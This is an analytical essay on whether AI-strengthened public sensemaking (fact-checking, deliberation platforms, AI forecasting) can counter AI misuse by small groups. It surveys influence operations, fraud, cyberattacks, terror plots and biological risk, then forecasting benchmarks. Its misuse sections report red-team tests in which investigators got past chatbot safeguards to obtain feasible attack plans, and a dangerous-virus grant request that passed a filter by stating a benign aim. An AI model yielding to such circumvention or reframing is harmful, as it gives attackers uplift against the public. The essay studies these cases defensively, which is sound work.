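# Can AI-strengthened public sensemaking outpace AI-enabled misuse by small groups?

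## The strategy and the argument for it

Sensemaking is how a society finds out what is happening, checks it, predicts what comes next and agrees what to do. Newspapers, courts, statistical offices, scientific journals and people arguing online all do part of it. In the past few years, a loose group of researchers and technologists have proposed using artificial intelligence to do this work faster and better. They hope that a society that sees its dangers more clearly will be better at protecting itself from them.

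One of those dangers is small-group misuse, meaning deliberate harm that one person, or a group without the resources of a state, does with AI. Examples include making a pathogen, breaking into a hospital's computers, and flooding a city with fabricated reports during an emergency. AI gives the attacker uplift, which is ability beyond what search engines, textbooks and ordinary software already provided.

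### Three families of tools

AI fact-checking attaches evidence to claims where people read them. The working model is Community Notes, a programme on the social network X in which users write short corrections to posts and rate each other's corrections. A bridging algorithm scores notes higher when people who usually disagree both approve of them, and X shows the notes it rates "helpful" to everyone. *Design Sketches* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how to extend this to the whole web. A classifier would predict whether a broad range of readers would find a note useful on a given page, a language model would write the note and a sourced report behind it, and the browser would display the note beside the text. Ratings from actual readers would then correct the classifier. Forethought guesses that this would take roughly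 1,000 tokens (word fragments that a model produces) for each tweet and cost one to ten cents, which is very little for a post with thousands of readers. Flagging misleading rhetoric sentence by sentence would cost more. An hour's reading holds about 600 sentences, and five model calls for each would use 3 million tokens in total, costing at least a dollar and perhaps hundreds.

The other sketches in the set would score public figures on how their past claims and promises turned out, trace a claim back to its original data, and test AI systems for bias by swapping the company or ideology in an otherwise identical question. Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from changed incentives. In a "low-honesty equilibrium", people lie a lot because nobody penalises them, and easier checking could move a society towards the opposite state. But Forethought limits this argument to non-anonymous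 speakers, so it doesn't cover somebody running a hundred fake accounts, who has no reputation to lose. The tools are also most useful when many people use them, and most people won't go looking for them. Forethought suggests building them into existing platforms or having them serve experts, much as weather satellites improve forecasts for people who never look at satellite data.

Deliberation platforms help many people exchange reasons and find statements they can jointly accept. On pol.is, for example, participants submit short statements and vote on one another's, and the software groups people who vote alike and looks for statements with support in every group. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, writes in *d/acc* (2025) that Community Notes and pol.is use very similar ideas, though Community Notes is built for highly adversarial settings and pol.is for reasonably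 cooperative ones. That difference will matter for any platform where the public debates how to stop attackers, because the attackers can join too.

Forecast aggregation combines many probability estimates into one. If three forecasters put the chance of an attack at 10%, 20% and 60%, the simplest aggregate is their average, 30%. In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if the event happens, and the price serves as the combined estimate. Forecasters judge whose estimates to trust by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (0 or 1), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. A 30% forecast scores 0.09 if no attack happens and 0.49 if one does. Forethought's *Design sketches: tools for strategic awareness* (2026) describes "ambient superforecasting", which would let anyone type in a question about the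 future and get odds as good as those of the best human forecasters.

### The societal uplift argument

The most concise argument for building all this is a forum post by Raymond Douglas, *'AI for societal uplift' as a path to victory* (2025). "Uplift" in the title means what society gains from AI, rather than what attackers gain, as it did above. Douglas's argument has three premises.

1. Almost nobody wants the world to end. If people end it anyway, the reason will be that they were not good enough at solving collective action problems, steering their institutions or working out what was true.
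2. There is some level of competence at those things, possibly a very high one, above which a society can remove most of the risk that it destroys itself, perhaps permanently.
3. AI gets riskier as it advances, but it also makes possible far better coordination and decisions than any society has managed before.

Douglas concludes that raising collective competence should be a core strategy against existential catastrophe, and plausibly a higher priority than technical alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. The strategy is attractive partly because people can build the tools without waiting for anyone's agreement, and because progress tends to make further progress easier. Douglas admits that the easy way to make a civilisation coherent is to put a dictator in charge, so the hard part is becoming coherent while still aiming for what is good.

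One reader challenged the second premise in the comments, guessing that no such threshold exists because improving how a society thinks is a task without an end. Douglas agreed and instead proposed a tipping point, past which society can keep solving new problems as they come up. This is easier to believe but much weaker, since it only works if the problems come up slowly enough.

Speed was also the worry about the third premise, that the tools will be good, cheap and widespread before the danger arrives. Douglas conceded that the plan would fail if AI capabilities took off very fast, but thought that society was getting far less out of existing models than it could. On Douglas's estimate, Claude 4, Anthropic's mid-2025 model, might already be good enough for the uses that need everybody to have a model. The uses that need stronger AI, such as international negotiation, need it in only a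 few hands. Developers have overtaken Claude 4 several times since, so on this estimate the shortfall is now mostly in adoption. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* also supports the premise, arguing that as AI takes over more research and development, anyone who uses enough computing power will be able to build strong versions of these tools quickly.

Lukas Finnveden had made a related argument a year earlier, in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024). Finnveden thinks most of the risk of human extinction, and of AI takeover, comes from "unforced errors", or avoidable mistakes. The great majority of powerful people want neither outcome, but many of them underestimate the danger. Finnveden's probability of takeover would more than halve if people held well-calibrated beliefs about it. Finnveden also strongly suspects that the powerful majority could stop those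 who do want extinction.

Douglas's first premise omits that last step, which matters most for small-group misuse. The step also has the least support, since Finnveden offers it only as a suspicion.

### People who do want the harm

When a catastrophe would come from a mistake, informing the person about to make it may be enough to prevent it. A laboratory director who learns that an experiment could start a pandemic will probably cancel it. Someone who wants to start a pandemic will not, and better public information might even help that person plan. So the first premise fails for people who intend to cause harm, and the strategy then depends entirely on the rest of the public finding and stopping them.

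The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the starkest account of how hard that could be. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

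- states cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make strongly condemned crimes virtually impossible;
- no reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems;
- human motives vary widely, and they include those of an "apocalyptic residual", people who would act to destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Small groups matter most for what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which mass destruction becomes too easy. He imagines a world where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. The more destructive a weapon is, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If they could instead spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, civilisation would probably be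 gone within a few years.

Deterrence does not solve this, because members of the residual are undeterrable: certain capture would not put them off. Reducing their number helps less than one would expect. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual, which is about 8,000 people worldwide. Nobody knows how many of them it would take to cause devastation with some future technology. It might be one, if the weapon spreads by itself, or it might be thousands. Suppose that the required number is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between 1 and 8,000. Cutting the residual to 4,000 then averts devastation only if the required number lies between 4,000 and 8,000, and the chance of that is log 2 / log 8,000, or about 8%. (Bostrom, reasoning the same way without fixing the figures, suggests a reduction of 5% or 10%.)

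The same calculation applies to attackers who are caught in time. Under those assumptions, a defence that reaches 90% of plots lowers the risk of devastation by about a quarter, and one that reaches 99% lowers it by about half. This gap between the share of plots reached and the reduction in risk is specific to black balls. Harm from fraud or ransomware adds up case by case, so stopping half of the attackers prevents roughly half of the damage.

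Bostrom's general remedy for Type-1 vulnerabilities is extremely effective preventive policing. In the most extreme version he imagines, everybody wears a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones whose feed AI systems interpret in real time, with officers on call to intervene. It would cost about $140 a person each year, less than 1% of world GDP. He acknowledges that the paper leaves out almost all of the case against such a system, and he treats the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. His questions about when interception can work are useful even to readers who oppose the system: how long preparation takes, how visible it is, and whether an observer can tell it apart from permitted activities.

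### Defensive acceleration

Buterin read the same paper but proposes a different solution. In *d/acc* he defines defensive acceleration as building technologies that shift the balance between offence and defence towards defence, without handing more power to central authorities. He rejects the freedom tag because he thinks central authorities are often the source of the risk. His example is Covid, when the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. One of his categories is information defence. He separates it from cyber defence because reasonable people agree that someone breaking into a wallet is the attacker, but may disagree about who is attacking whom when a rumour is disputed. His standard examples of information defence are Community Notes and prediction markets.

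In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin answers Bostrom more directly by arguing that defence should "armor the sheep" more and "hunt down all the wolves" less. The essay replies to a scenario in which a superhuman AI kills nearly everyone with engineered diseases. Buterin guesses that cleaner indoor air could cut airborne transmission by a factor of 4, instant notice of infection by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut transmission by a factor of 18, enough to stop even measles from spreading. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the combined effect. Still, the approach has one large advantage over policing, because an air filter works even when nobody has identified the attacker.

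Filters only help if people buy them, though, and that depends on sensemaking. Buterin says his whole plan depends on no adversary controlling the flow of information so thoroughly that people stop wanting to defend themselves. He would give individuals an AI that runs on their own device and checks what they see for them. Since universal adoption would be slow, politicians, civil servants and key company staff should get these tools first.

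This answers Bostrom quite well for airborne disease, if the equipment gets built. Buterin concedes that his biological arguments do not cover mirror life (organisms made of mirror-image molecules) or mosquito-sized drones, and he considers military-adjacent actors, not lone fanatics, the main source of risk. He says the most compelling objection he has received is that timelines may be too short for the good technologies to arrive in time. *Beyond Defensive Technology* objects that defensive tools protect whatever order exists. For example, a system that predicts terrorist attacks can also predict uprisings against a dictator.

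### The internet precedent and hostile factions

One commenter on Douglas's post objected that somebody in 1980 who heard about both the internet and Claude 4 would have expected the internet to do more for coordination and good sense, but in practice it was not great at either. Another reader remembered the early internet as surprisingly cooperative and dated its decline to when Facebook started optimising for engagement. Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* takes a similarly mixed view of AI, which could improve people's grasp of what is true, unintentionally weaken it, or help malicious actors who want to destroy it.

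Douglas accepted that current models will by default make things both better and worse, but gave some reasons why AI might still go better than the internet did. The problems are more pressing, and the average head of a leading AI lab worries about causing extinction. Control over AI is concentrated, which may make it easier to steer. Much of the benefit also comes from informing a limited number of powerful decision makers. These are decent reasons to expect better treaties and better oversight of AI labs. They give less reason to expect better protection against misuse by small groups, where a shop assistant or a flatmate may be the first to see a sign of trouble, and where attackers can run models that no lab controls any longer.

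A second commenter asked why the result would not be a few factions, each peaceful and well coordinated internally but wrong about something crucial and in bitter conflict with the others. Douglas did not answer in the thread. Bridging algorithms partly answer the question because they reward agreement across factions, but this only helps while the factions still share a platform.

Someone else suspected that "good enough" coordination might require people to live like drones in a hive. Douglas thought this possible but unlikely, because society does not have to rule out very many things "unless we're in an extremely vulnerable world", which is Bostrom's hypothesis.

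Short of that world, defending against a small group's plot takes five steps. People have to forecast the kind of attack early enough to prepare, notice the particular plot before it is carried out, correct the false claims that conceal it or that it spreads, agree on a countermeasure the public will accept, and act before the attackers do. If any step fails, the defence fails. A health department can foresee an outbreak and detect it within days, but still lose a critical month because half the city thinks the warning is a hoax. Even if each step succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole defence succeeds only 59% of the time.

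## Which kinds of misuse public awareness can reach

Those five steps assume that the public has something to observe, which is truer of some crimes than others. A fabricated story about a candidate has to reach voters, but someone growing a pathogen in a rented laboratory wants to keep it secret until people fall ill. Three questions help distinguish these cases.

1. Does the harm work through what people believe? A romance scam lasts only as long as the victim believes in the romance, so a correction that convinces the victim also ends the harm. A stolen password opens the account whatever anybody believes.
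2. Can the public see any stage of it before the harm? The public includes customers, neighbours, shop assistants and independent researchers. It does not include an AI company reading its own logs, unless the company tells someone.
3. Does the harm add up over many attempts, or is one success enough? Fraud adds up, whereas a single engineered pandemic could be the kind of catastrophe that Bostrom describes.

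The evidence also comes in three kinds of differing strength, which news coverage tends to conflate. Observed harm means an attacker used AI and somebody lost money, data or their life. An attempt means an attacker used AI but failed or was stopped. In a test, researchers pose as attackers and record what the AI gives them. None of these alone shows uplift, the extra capability AI gives an attacker, because an attacker who used a chatbot might have done just as well with a search engine.

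| Kind of misuse | Works through belief? | Visible to the public before the harm? | Adds up, or one success enough? | Firmest evidence of AI use by late 2026 | What sensemaking can work on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence operations | Yes | Yes, the attacker has to publish | Mostly adds up | Observed, mostly with small audiences | The content and the accounts behind it |
| Fraud and impersonation | Yes | Partly: each victim sees one conversation | Adds up | Observed, on a large scale | Victims' suspicions, once pooled |
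| Cyberattack | Only where it tricks people | Weak points often, the intrusion rarely | Mostly adds up, but one supplier can expose hundreds of firms | Observed, with large thefts of data | Weak points beforehand, warnings afterwards |
| Conventional violence | Recruitment does, the attack does not | Sometimes, to people near the attacker | Adds up | Observed in a deadly bombing and an insurgency; about a dozen plots in Europe and North America | Signs of preparation |
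| Biological or chemical attack | No | Hardly ever | One success may be enough if a pathogen spreads | Tests, and research with no known intent to harm | Little before release, much more after it |

Public sensemaking can directly counter influence operations and fraud, because defending against them is mostly a matter of recognising the deception. It can partly help against cyberattacks and violence. It can do almost nothing about a secret laboratory until a late stage, and a single failure there could do the most harm.

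### Influence operations and fraud

The fullest record of real cases is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic picked the cases for being notable and novel, so they do not show what typical misuse looks like. The company also sees only what people do with its own models and has a commercial interest in looking vigilant. The cases are still good evidence of what small groups can now do, though not of how often they do it.

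Several of the nine influence operations belonged to governments or state broadcasters, which puts them outside small-group misuse, but others were much smaller. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts and ran a program that produced invented news in batches of 15 headlines, 3 stories and 15 image prompts. It produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, meant for live video on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. Anthropic traced another operation to a French advertising agency, which had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 invented news sites. More than 250 fake accounts on X commented on them.

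Neither the agency's network nor the Bangladeshi operation seems to have found much of an audience. Anthropic grades reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one, for content that stays in a single community on a single platform, up to six. The agency's network scored two. The Bangladeshi operation scored three because matching videos turned up on several platforms, though Anthropic found no evidence that they reached anyone beyond the accounts posting them. State media, which already had radio and television stations, reached the widest real audiences. So AI has made it very easy to write fabricated news in large quantities, but so far it seems to have done little to help that news reach and deceive people.

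These operations also leave traces that outsiders can find. In September 2025 the agency's sites posted almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Anthropic learned of a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic from a tip by All Eyes on Wagner, an independent investigative project. Although a state ran that operation, it is encouraging that outside investigators noticed it before Anthropic did.

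Seeing the content is easier than reaching the people who believe it. The Bangladeshi operator wrote for rural viewers with limited literacy, and boasted in internal notes that "no one knows the news is fake". A written correction under a post does little to help someone watching a livestream. Anthropic also could not identify all the channels that carried the material.

Fraud depends on belief too, but each victim sees only a small part of it. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play the characters on more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 invented people, about 2.36 million messages and at least 25,000 real users. Users bought in-app coins to keep the conversations going, but Anthropic gives no total for their losses. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real gig workers, who took the video calls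 that the AI could not. The year before, Anthropic (2025) had listed among its fraud cases a romance-scam bot that wrote dating messages for other scammers. The dating apps used much the same method on a larger scale.

An AI company would have struggled to catch this from any one conversation, because the studio's instructions to the model read like those of an ordinary companion app. Claude stayed in character in effectively every exchange that Anthropic sampled. The studio kept track of which users had begun to suspect that they were talking to a bot, and only the studio could see those suspicions together. A public tool that let users compare notes would counter the fraud by letting them pool their suspicions without access to the studio's systems. It could also have caught behavior that Apple's and Google's reviews were likely to miss, since the studio had built the apps to behave differently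 during those reviews.

### Cyberattacks

Cyberattacks provide the clearest record of AI-aided harm by small groups. In the spring of 2026, one French-speaking activist targeted European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, using Claude through access keys stolen from paying customers. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the activist had broken into at least 14. The activist took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform, including people's political opinions, then built an anonymously hosted dark-web search engine that let visitors look up people affiliated with the targeted movement by name.

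Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it, worked even faster. In one case, they went from a stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. An affiliate also broke into one software supplier and gained access to the data of about 200 of its customers.

Anthropic believes that campaigns like these would have needed many skilled operators only a year earlier. This is an investigator's judgement made without a comparison group, but the number of victims per attacker makes it believable. The attackers relied on stolen credentials, unpatched devices and phishing, which are all familiar methods. AI mostly supplied labour, while humans still chose the targets and decided how to make money from them. In some of the most serious break-ins, a human directed every step. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reports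 in its summary, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), that 67.3% of the 832 accounts Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026 had used AI for offensive tooling such as malware.

Running cyberattacks with AI spread quickly to small groups. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a Chinese state-sponsored group that had AI carry out its attacks largely autonomously. Less than a year later, Anthropic found that every class of attacker it investigated was using AI this way, partly because anyone can download software that does much of the job.

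Some cyberattacks depend on making someone believe something false, as when ShinyHunters affiliates used phone calls and phishing to trick employees into giving them access. In other cyberattacks, a fact-checker has little to correct. The leaked personal records in the activist's search engine, for example, are harmful because they are accurate.

Three hours is also too short for any public discussion. But the weaknesses that attackers use are often publicly visible long before the attack. One ShinyHunters affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside, and defenders can run the same search. Public knowledge helps most before an attacker has picked a victim and after an attack, when victims tell others what to look for. But Anthropic watched a Russian espionage group, apparently linked to the state, use AI agents to rebuild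 its malware whenever a security product recognised it. If criminals do the same, published descriptions of earlier malware will protect fewer people.

### Conventional violence

A bombing at the Red Fort in New Delhi killed people in November 2025. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism found that the Al Qaeda-aligned cell had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making beforehand. The finding does not show whether the cell would have succeeded without ChatGPT.

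The closest thing to testimony about whether AI is useful to militants comes from Boko Haram, the jihadist insurgency based in Nigeria. *"Tell me how to make a bomb"* (International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, 2026) cites interviews in which militants told Cambridge researchers that they used chatbots "a lot", including to improve their weapons and tactics. In *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026), Juelich writes that the group has integrated AI into combat and daily operations. Militants have reasons to exaggerate, but they are better placed than most outsiders to know whether the tools help.

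ICCT counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. One suspect was a Montreal teenager whom police arrested in August 2026 over an alleged plan to attack a school. The total is small, but it can include only plots that came to light. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington expects AI's overall effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary" and places propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. Both depend on persuading people, so the public can contest more of this misuse than the attacks alone would suggest.

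Some attempts have been more ambitious. A cell in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and test-fired one. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the cell asked Claude why. A small freelance team in Russia trying to build a swarm of attack drones got as far as loading its code onto real circuit boards. Anthropic found that both groups already had the hardware and the expertise, so they were using AI in place of programmers. The Yemeni cell also had plans for a ballistic missile with a range above 2,000 km, which suggests it had more backing than most small groups.

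The most alarming figures come from tests of chatbots, and they need careful interpretation. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, released *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's blog post *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) describes the test. GAO randomly assigned each of the four most used chatbots to one of two scenarios, a mass-casualty explosive or an attack on the electrical grid. After getting around the safeguards, its investigators obtained what they judged a feasible plan from every chatbot, in under 12 hours each.

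Tech Against Terrorism ran a broader test, putting hundreds of requests to more than 130 models. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported in October 2026 that three in five failed. Under the organisation's rules, a model fails if it scores below 90 out of 100 or gives even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. This standard is sensible because an attacker may need only one answer, but a model can fail it without helping terrorists most of the time.

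In an earlier test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN, researchers posed as 13-year-old boys planning shootings, assassinations and bombings, and eight of ten popular chatbots were willing to help. Only Claude reliably discouraged them, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Yet Claude was one of the four chatbots that gave GAO a plan a few months later. Safeguards that hold against a blunt request from a supposed teenager can fail against patient professionals. Neither result shows how much better the plans were than ones made with ordinary web searches, and an attacker with a plan still has most of the work to do.

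The public's best chance of preventing violence comes from people near an attacker, who sometimes notice something beforehand. Chatbots may make this slightly less likely, because someone who would once have asked an acquaintance or an online forum for help can now ask a chatbot, and then perhaps only the company that runs it can see the question.

### Biological and chemical attack

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, treats a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack by terrorists as still to come. The evidence for biology therefore consists mainly of tests and ambiguous research.

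In January 2024 the research organisation RAND published an early trial with 15 red teams (groups playing the attacker), some with access to language models and some without. According to Longterm Wiki, access made no statistically significant difference to the viability of their plans. That result was reassuring, but the trial was too small to detect anything but a large effect, and the models it used are now several generations old.

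Evaluations had shown that Anthropic's 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology. The company says the evidence for its current models is uncertain and it can no longer promise this, so it has put stronger restrictions on them. SFist's *Scientists say AI bots gave them advice on creating biological weapons* (2026) reports that biosecurity experts testing chatbots have received detailed answers about turning pathogens into weapons. These tests overstate what a beginner would get, because an expert knows what to ask and can recognise a good answer. But beginners tend to get stuck when an experiment fails, which is when AI might help them most. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites a warning of this kind from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The paper splits the expected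 harm from catastrophic terrorism into the number of attempts, the share that succeed and the severity of each success. It concludes with moderate confidence that AI-assisted planning is likely to raise two of these, and that there is a realistic possibility it will raise the third. Its uncertainty is greatest for biological attacks.

None of Anthropic's five biological cases is a small-group attack. All involve working scientists, most with links to state institutions or state-funded research, and Anthropic does not assert that any of them meant harm. The amount of help they got varied widely. One researcher planning bird flu experiments could use only Anthropic's weakest models because filters blocked the work on stronger ones, and the company judged the assistance mainly clerical. Another user had the much stronger Opus 5 draft a whole grant application on a family of dangerous viruses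 in about an hour. The filter allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.

As the grant application shows, intent is hard to detect here because the same experiment can serve a vaccine or a weapon, and someone who wants a weapon can describe the work as vaccine research. Anthropic adds that openly malicious requests often come from unsophisticated people. A defence that looks for stated intent will therefore catch amateurs more easily than the careful, capable attackers who matter most when one successful attack is enough.

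If an AI company struggles to detect misuse of its own system, the public has almost no chance of detecting it. Colleagues or suppliers might notice something odd, but few others will be in a position to. Even when a company does spot misuse, it may not tell anyone else. According to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026), OpenAI suspended the accounts of users who had obtained instructions for biological weapons but did not notify the authorities. The entry is an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, so it is weak evidence about that case, but companies could fail to report misuse wherever reporting is voluntary.

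Chemical attacks are just as hard for outsiders to see. But poisons do not spread from person to person, so the harm adds up attack by attack, as it does with bombs. With a contagious pathogen, a single release could be enough to cause widespread harm. The public also has a large part to play once people fall ill, because doctors have to recognise the outbreak and everyone else has to believe them and act on it.

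The public can also watch for mistakes made long before anyone enters a laboratory. The Belfer Center pre-mortem traces how specific mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a first major attack, and it ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how such an attack may occur. Outsiders can't watch a secret laboratory, but journalists, legislators and independent researchers can find out whether a company released a powerful model without adequate safeguards, and can object before an attacker uses it.

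## Forecasting the threat

A government has to decide before an attack whether to spend its money on air filters, DNA screening or cybersecurity, so it needs some idea of which attacks are becoming likelier and how much each safeguard would help. In the Forethought essay on AI for epistemics, Finnveden tentatively suggests that AI should improve faster at understanding and predicting the world than at building new technologies, partly because the wrong people might use those technologies to make bioweapons. But Finnveden notes that forecasters may have to wait years to find out whether they were right, while people who build a technology usually learn quickly whether it works.

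### How an AI forecaster works

Most AI forecasters are ordinary language models inside a program that does research for them and combines their answers. They might be asked, for example, whether the World Health Organization will declare an international emergency over hantavirus this year.

1. The program retrieves news. It splits the question into smaller ones, such as how many people are ill and whether they are infecting each other, turns these into searches, and throws out old or irrelevant results.
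2. It looks for a base rate, meaning how often such things have happened before. The WHO declared eight of these emergencies between 2009 and 2024, none of them over hantavirus, so the starting figure for one named disease in one year is low.
3. A model reasons from the base rate to a probability. Metaculus, a forecasting website that runs contests for AI systems, has its own bots write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one scenario that ends in "no" and one that ends in "yes". The prompt reminds them that the world usually changes slowly.
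4. The program asks the same question many times, often of several models, because even a single model's answers vary.
5. It aggregates the answers, for instance by taking the median.
6. It calibrates the result against its own record. If only 4% of the events it rated at 10% have happened, it reports its next 10% as 4%.

Developers vary this method. The Forecasting Research Institute's July 2026 post *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a Cassi AI system in which another model reads the reasoning behind all the answers before producing the final forecast.

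The main advantage of AI forecasters is how much they can read. Robert de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, estimates that a model can do in half an hour research that would take a skilled forecaster a week. For one question, an AI forecaster read Ethiopian election results in Amharic from the election board's PDFs. The essay also reports that these systems sometimes misapply probability, trust their own reasoning too much or fail to open a web page that any human could read. De Neufville works with Preseen, which built the forecaster that read the Amharic results, but had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best humans.

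Calibration is the forecasting step that transfers worst to catastrophes. A developer can correct a system's election forecasts against the results of many past elections, but there is no comparable record of engineered pandemics.

### AI against the best human forecasters

Testing an AI forecaster on past events is quick but risky, because the answer may turn up in its search results. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of claims that AI has matched the best humans, discusses a system that beat the median of a group of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Its Brier score was 0.108 against their 0.111 (lower is better). But the questions had already resolved, and the developers found leaked information in 1.65% of the search results. Contests on future events avoid this problem.

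One such contest is ForecastBench. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters were still ahead by 0.017 Brier points. AI had improved from 0.117 to 0.102 in about a year, and the paper projected that it would catch up around November 2026. By July several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute gives a p-value of 0.41 for the best of them, Cassi's system, so a gap that large would often arise by chance even if the two were equally accurate. The p-values for the xAI and Google DeepMind entries were between 0.14 and 0.16.

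This result calls for caution because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and the AI systems answered different questions later. The comparison therefore relies on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty, which becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasters stopped competing two years ago. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is fair. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged the problem and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

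The other objection concerns the half of the benchmark that uses questions from prediction markets. In the spring, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) put superforecasters at about 0.039 on these questions and the best AI at 0.059, where lower is better. By July, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecaster median. But ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price, which they can copy. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked all 527 forecasters on the site as of 11 August. Among those with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did worse than the market price, and none clearly beat it after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest, so both may be doing little more than matching the market on these questions.

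Metaculus provides a cleaner comparison because its professional forecasters ("Pros") answer the same questions as the bots in the same season, and the bots can't see the Pros' forecasts. The contest pools ten Pros into one team and the ten best bots into another. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Statistically clear win for the Pros? |
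|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The last row comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 1 December 2026). The Pros' lead was tiny compared with the variation from question to question (p = 0.935). Individual Pros still did somewhat better than individual bots, taking the top four places and six of the top ten. In the Metaculus Cup, which is open to everybody, bots held five of the top ten places, including first, on 20 August, while the tournament was still running.

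These results make it reasonable to treat the best AI systems as roughly equal to the best human forecasters on ordinary questions that resolve within months. The AI systems are also far cheaper. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Scott Alexander notes that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, and that general-purpose chatbots are only about six months behind the specialised systems. A city health department could therefore soon get forecasts of a quality that few governments could buy in 2024. But the contest questions are mostly about things like Tesla's quarterly deliveries, which are very different from questions about a catastrophic attack.

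### Combining forecasts of rare events

Suppose three forecasters put the chance of some kind of attack next year at 1%, 2% and 10%. Their average is 4.3%, and most of that comes from the 10% forecast.

Another common rule takes the geometric mean of the odds. It turns each probability into odds by dividing the chance that the event happens by the chance that it doesn't, which gives 1/99, 2/98 and 10/90. The cube root of their product is 0.0284, which corresponds to a probability of 2.8%. Many forecasters then "sharpen" the pooled odds by raising them to a power above 1. A power of 1.5 lowers the odds to 0.0048 and the probability to about 0.5%.

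The same three opinions give answers that differ ninefold depending on the rule used to combine them. If the attack would do $100 billion of damage, the average justifies spending up to $4.3 billion a year to prevent it, while the sharpened figure justifies about $0.5 billion. The choice of rule matters less for most ordinary questions. For example, opinions of 40%, 50% and 60% combine to 50% whichever rule a forecaster uses.

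Sharpening is meant to correct for forecasters who each hold only part of the evidence and so stay too close to 50%. This makes sense for an election between two strong candidates, but nobody starts from 50% when forecasting a rare disaster. If all three forecasters started from a base rate of 1%, their evidence has on balance raised their estimates, and sharpening should move the pooled figure further above 1%. Applying the same power of 1.5 relative to 1% rather than 50% gives 4.5% instead of 0.5%. Anyone publishing a pooled estimate of catastrophic risk should therefore publish the individual forecasts as well.

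A pool's accuracy also depends on whose forecasts it includes. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, far worse than the top ten. In the spring contest, Metaculus found little difference among teams of two to ten bots, but accuracy fell in larger teams as weaker bots joined.

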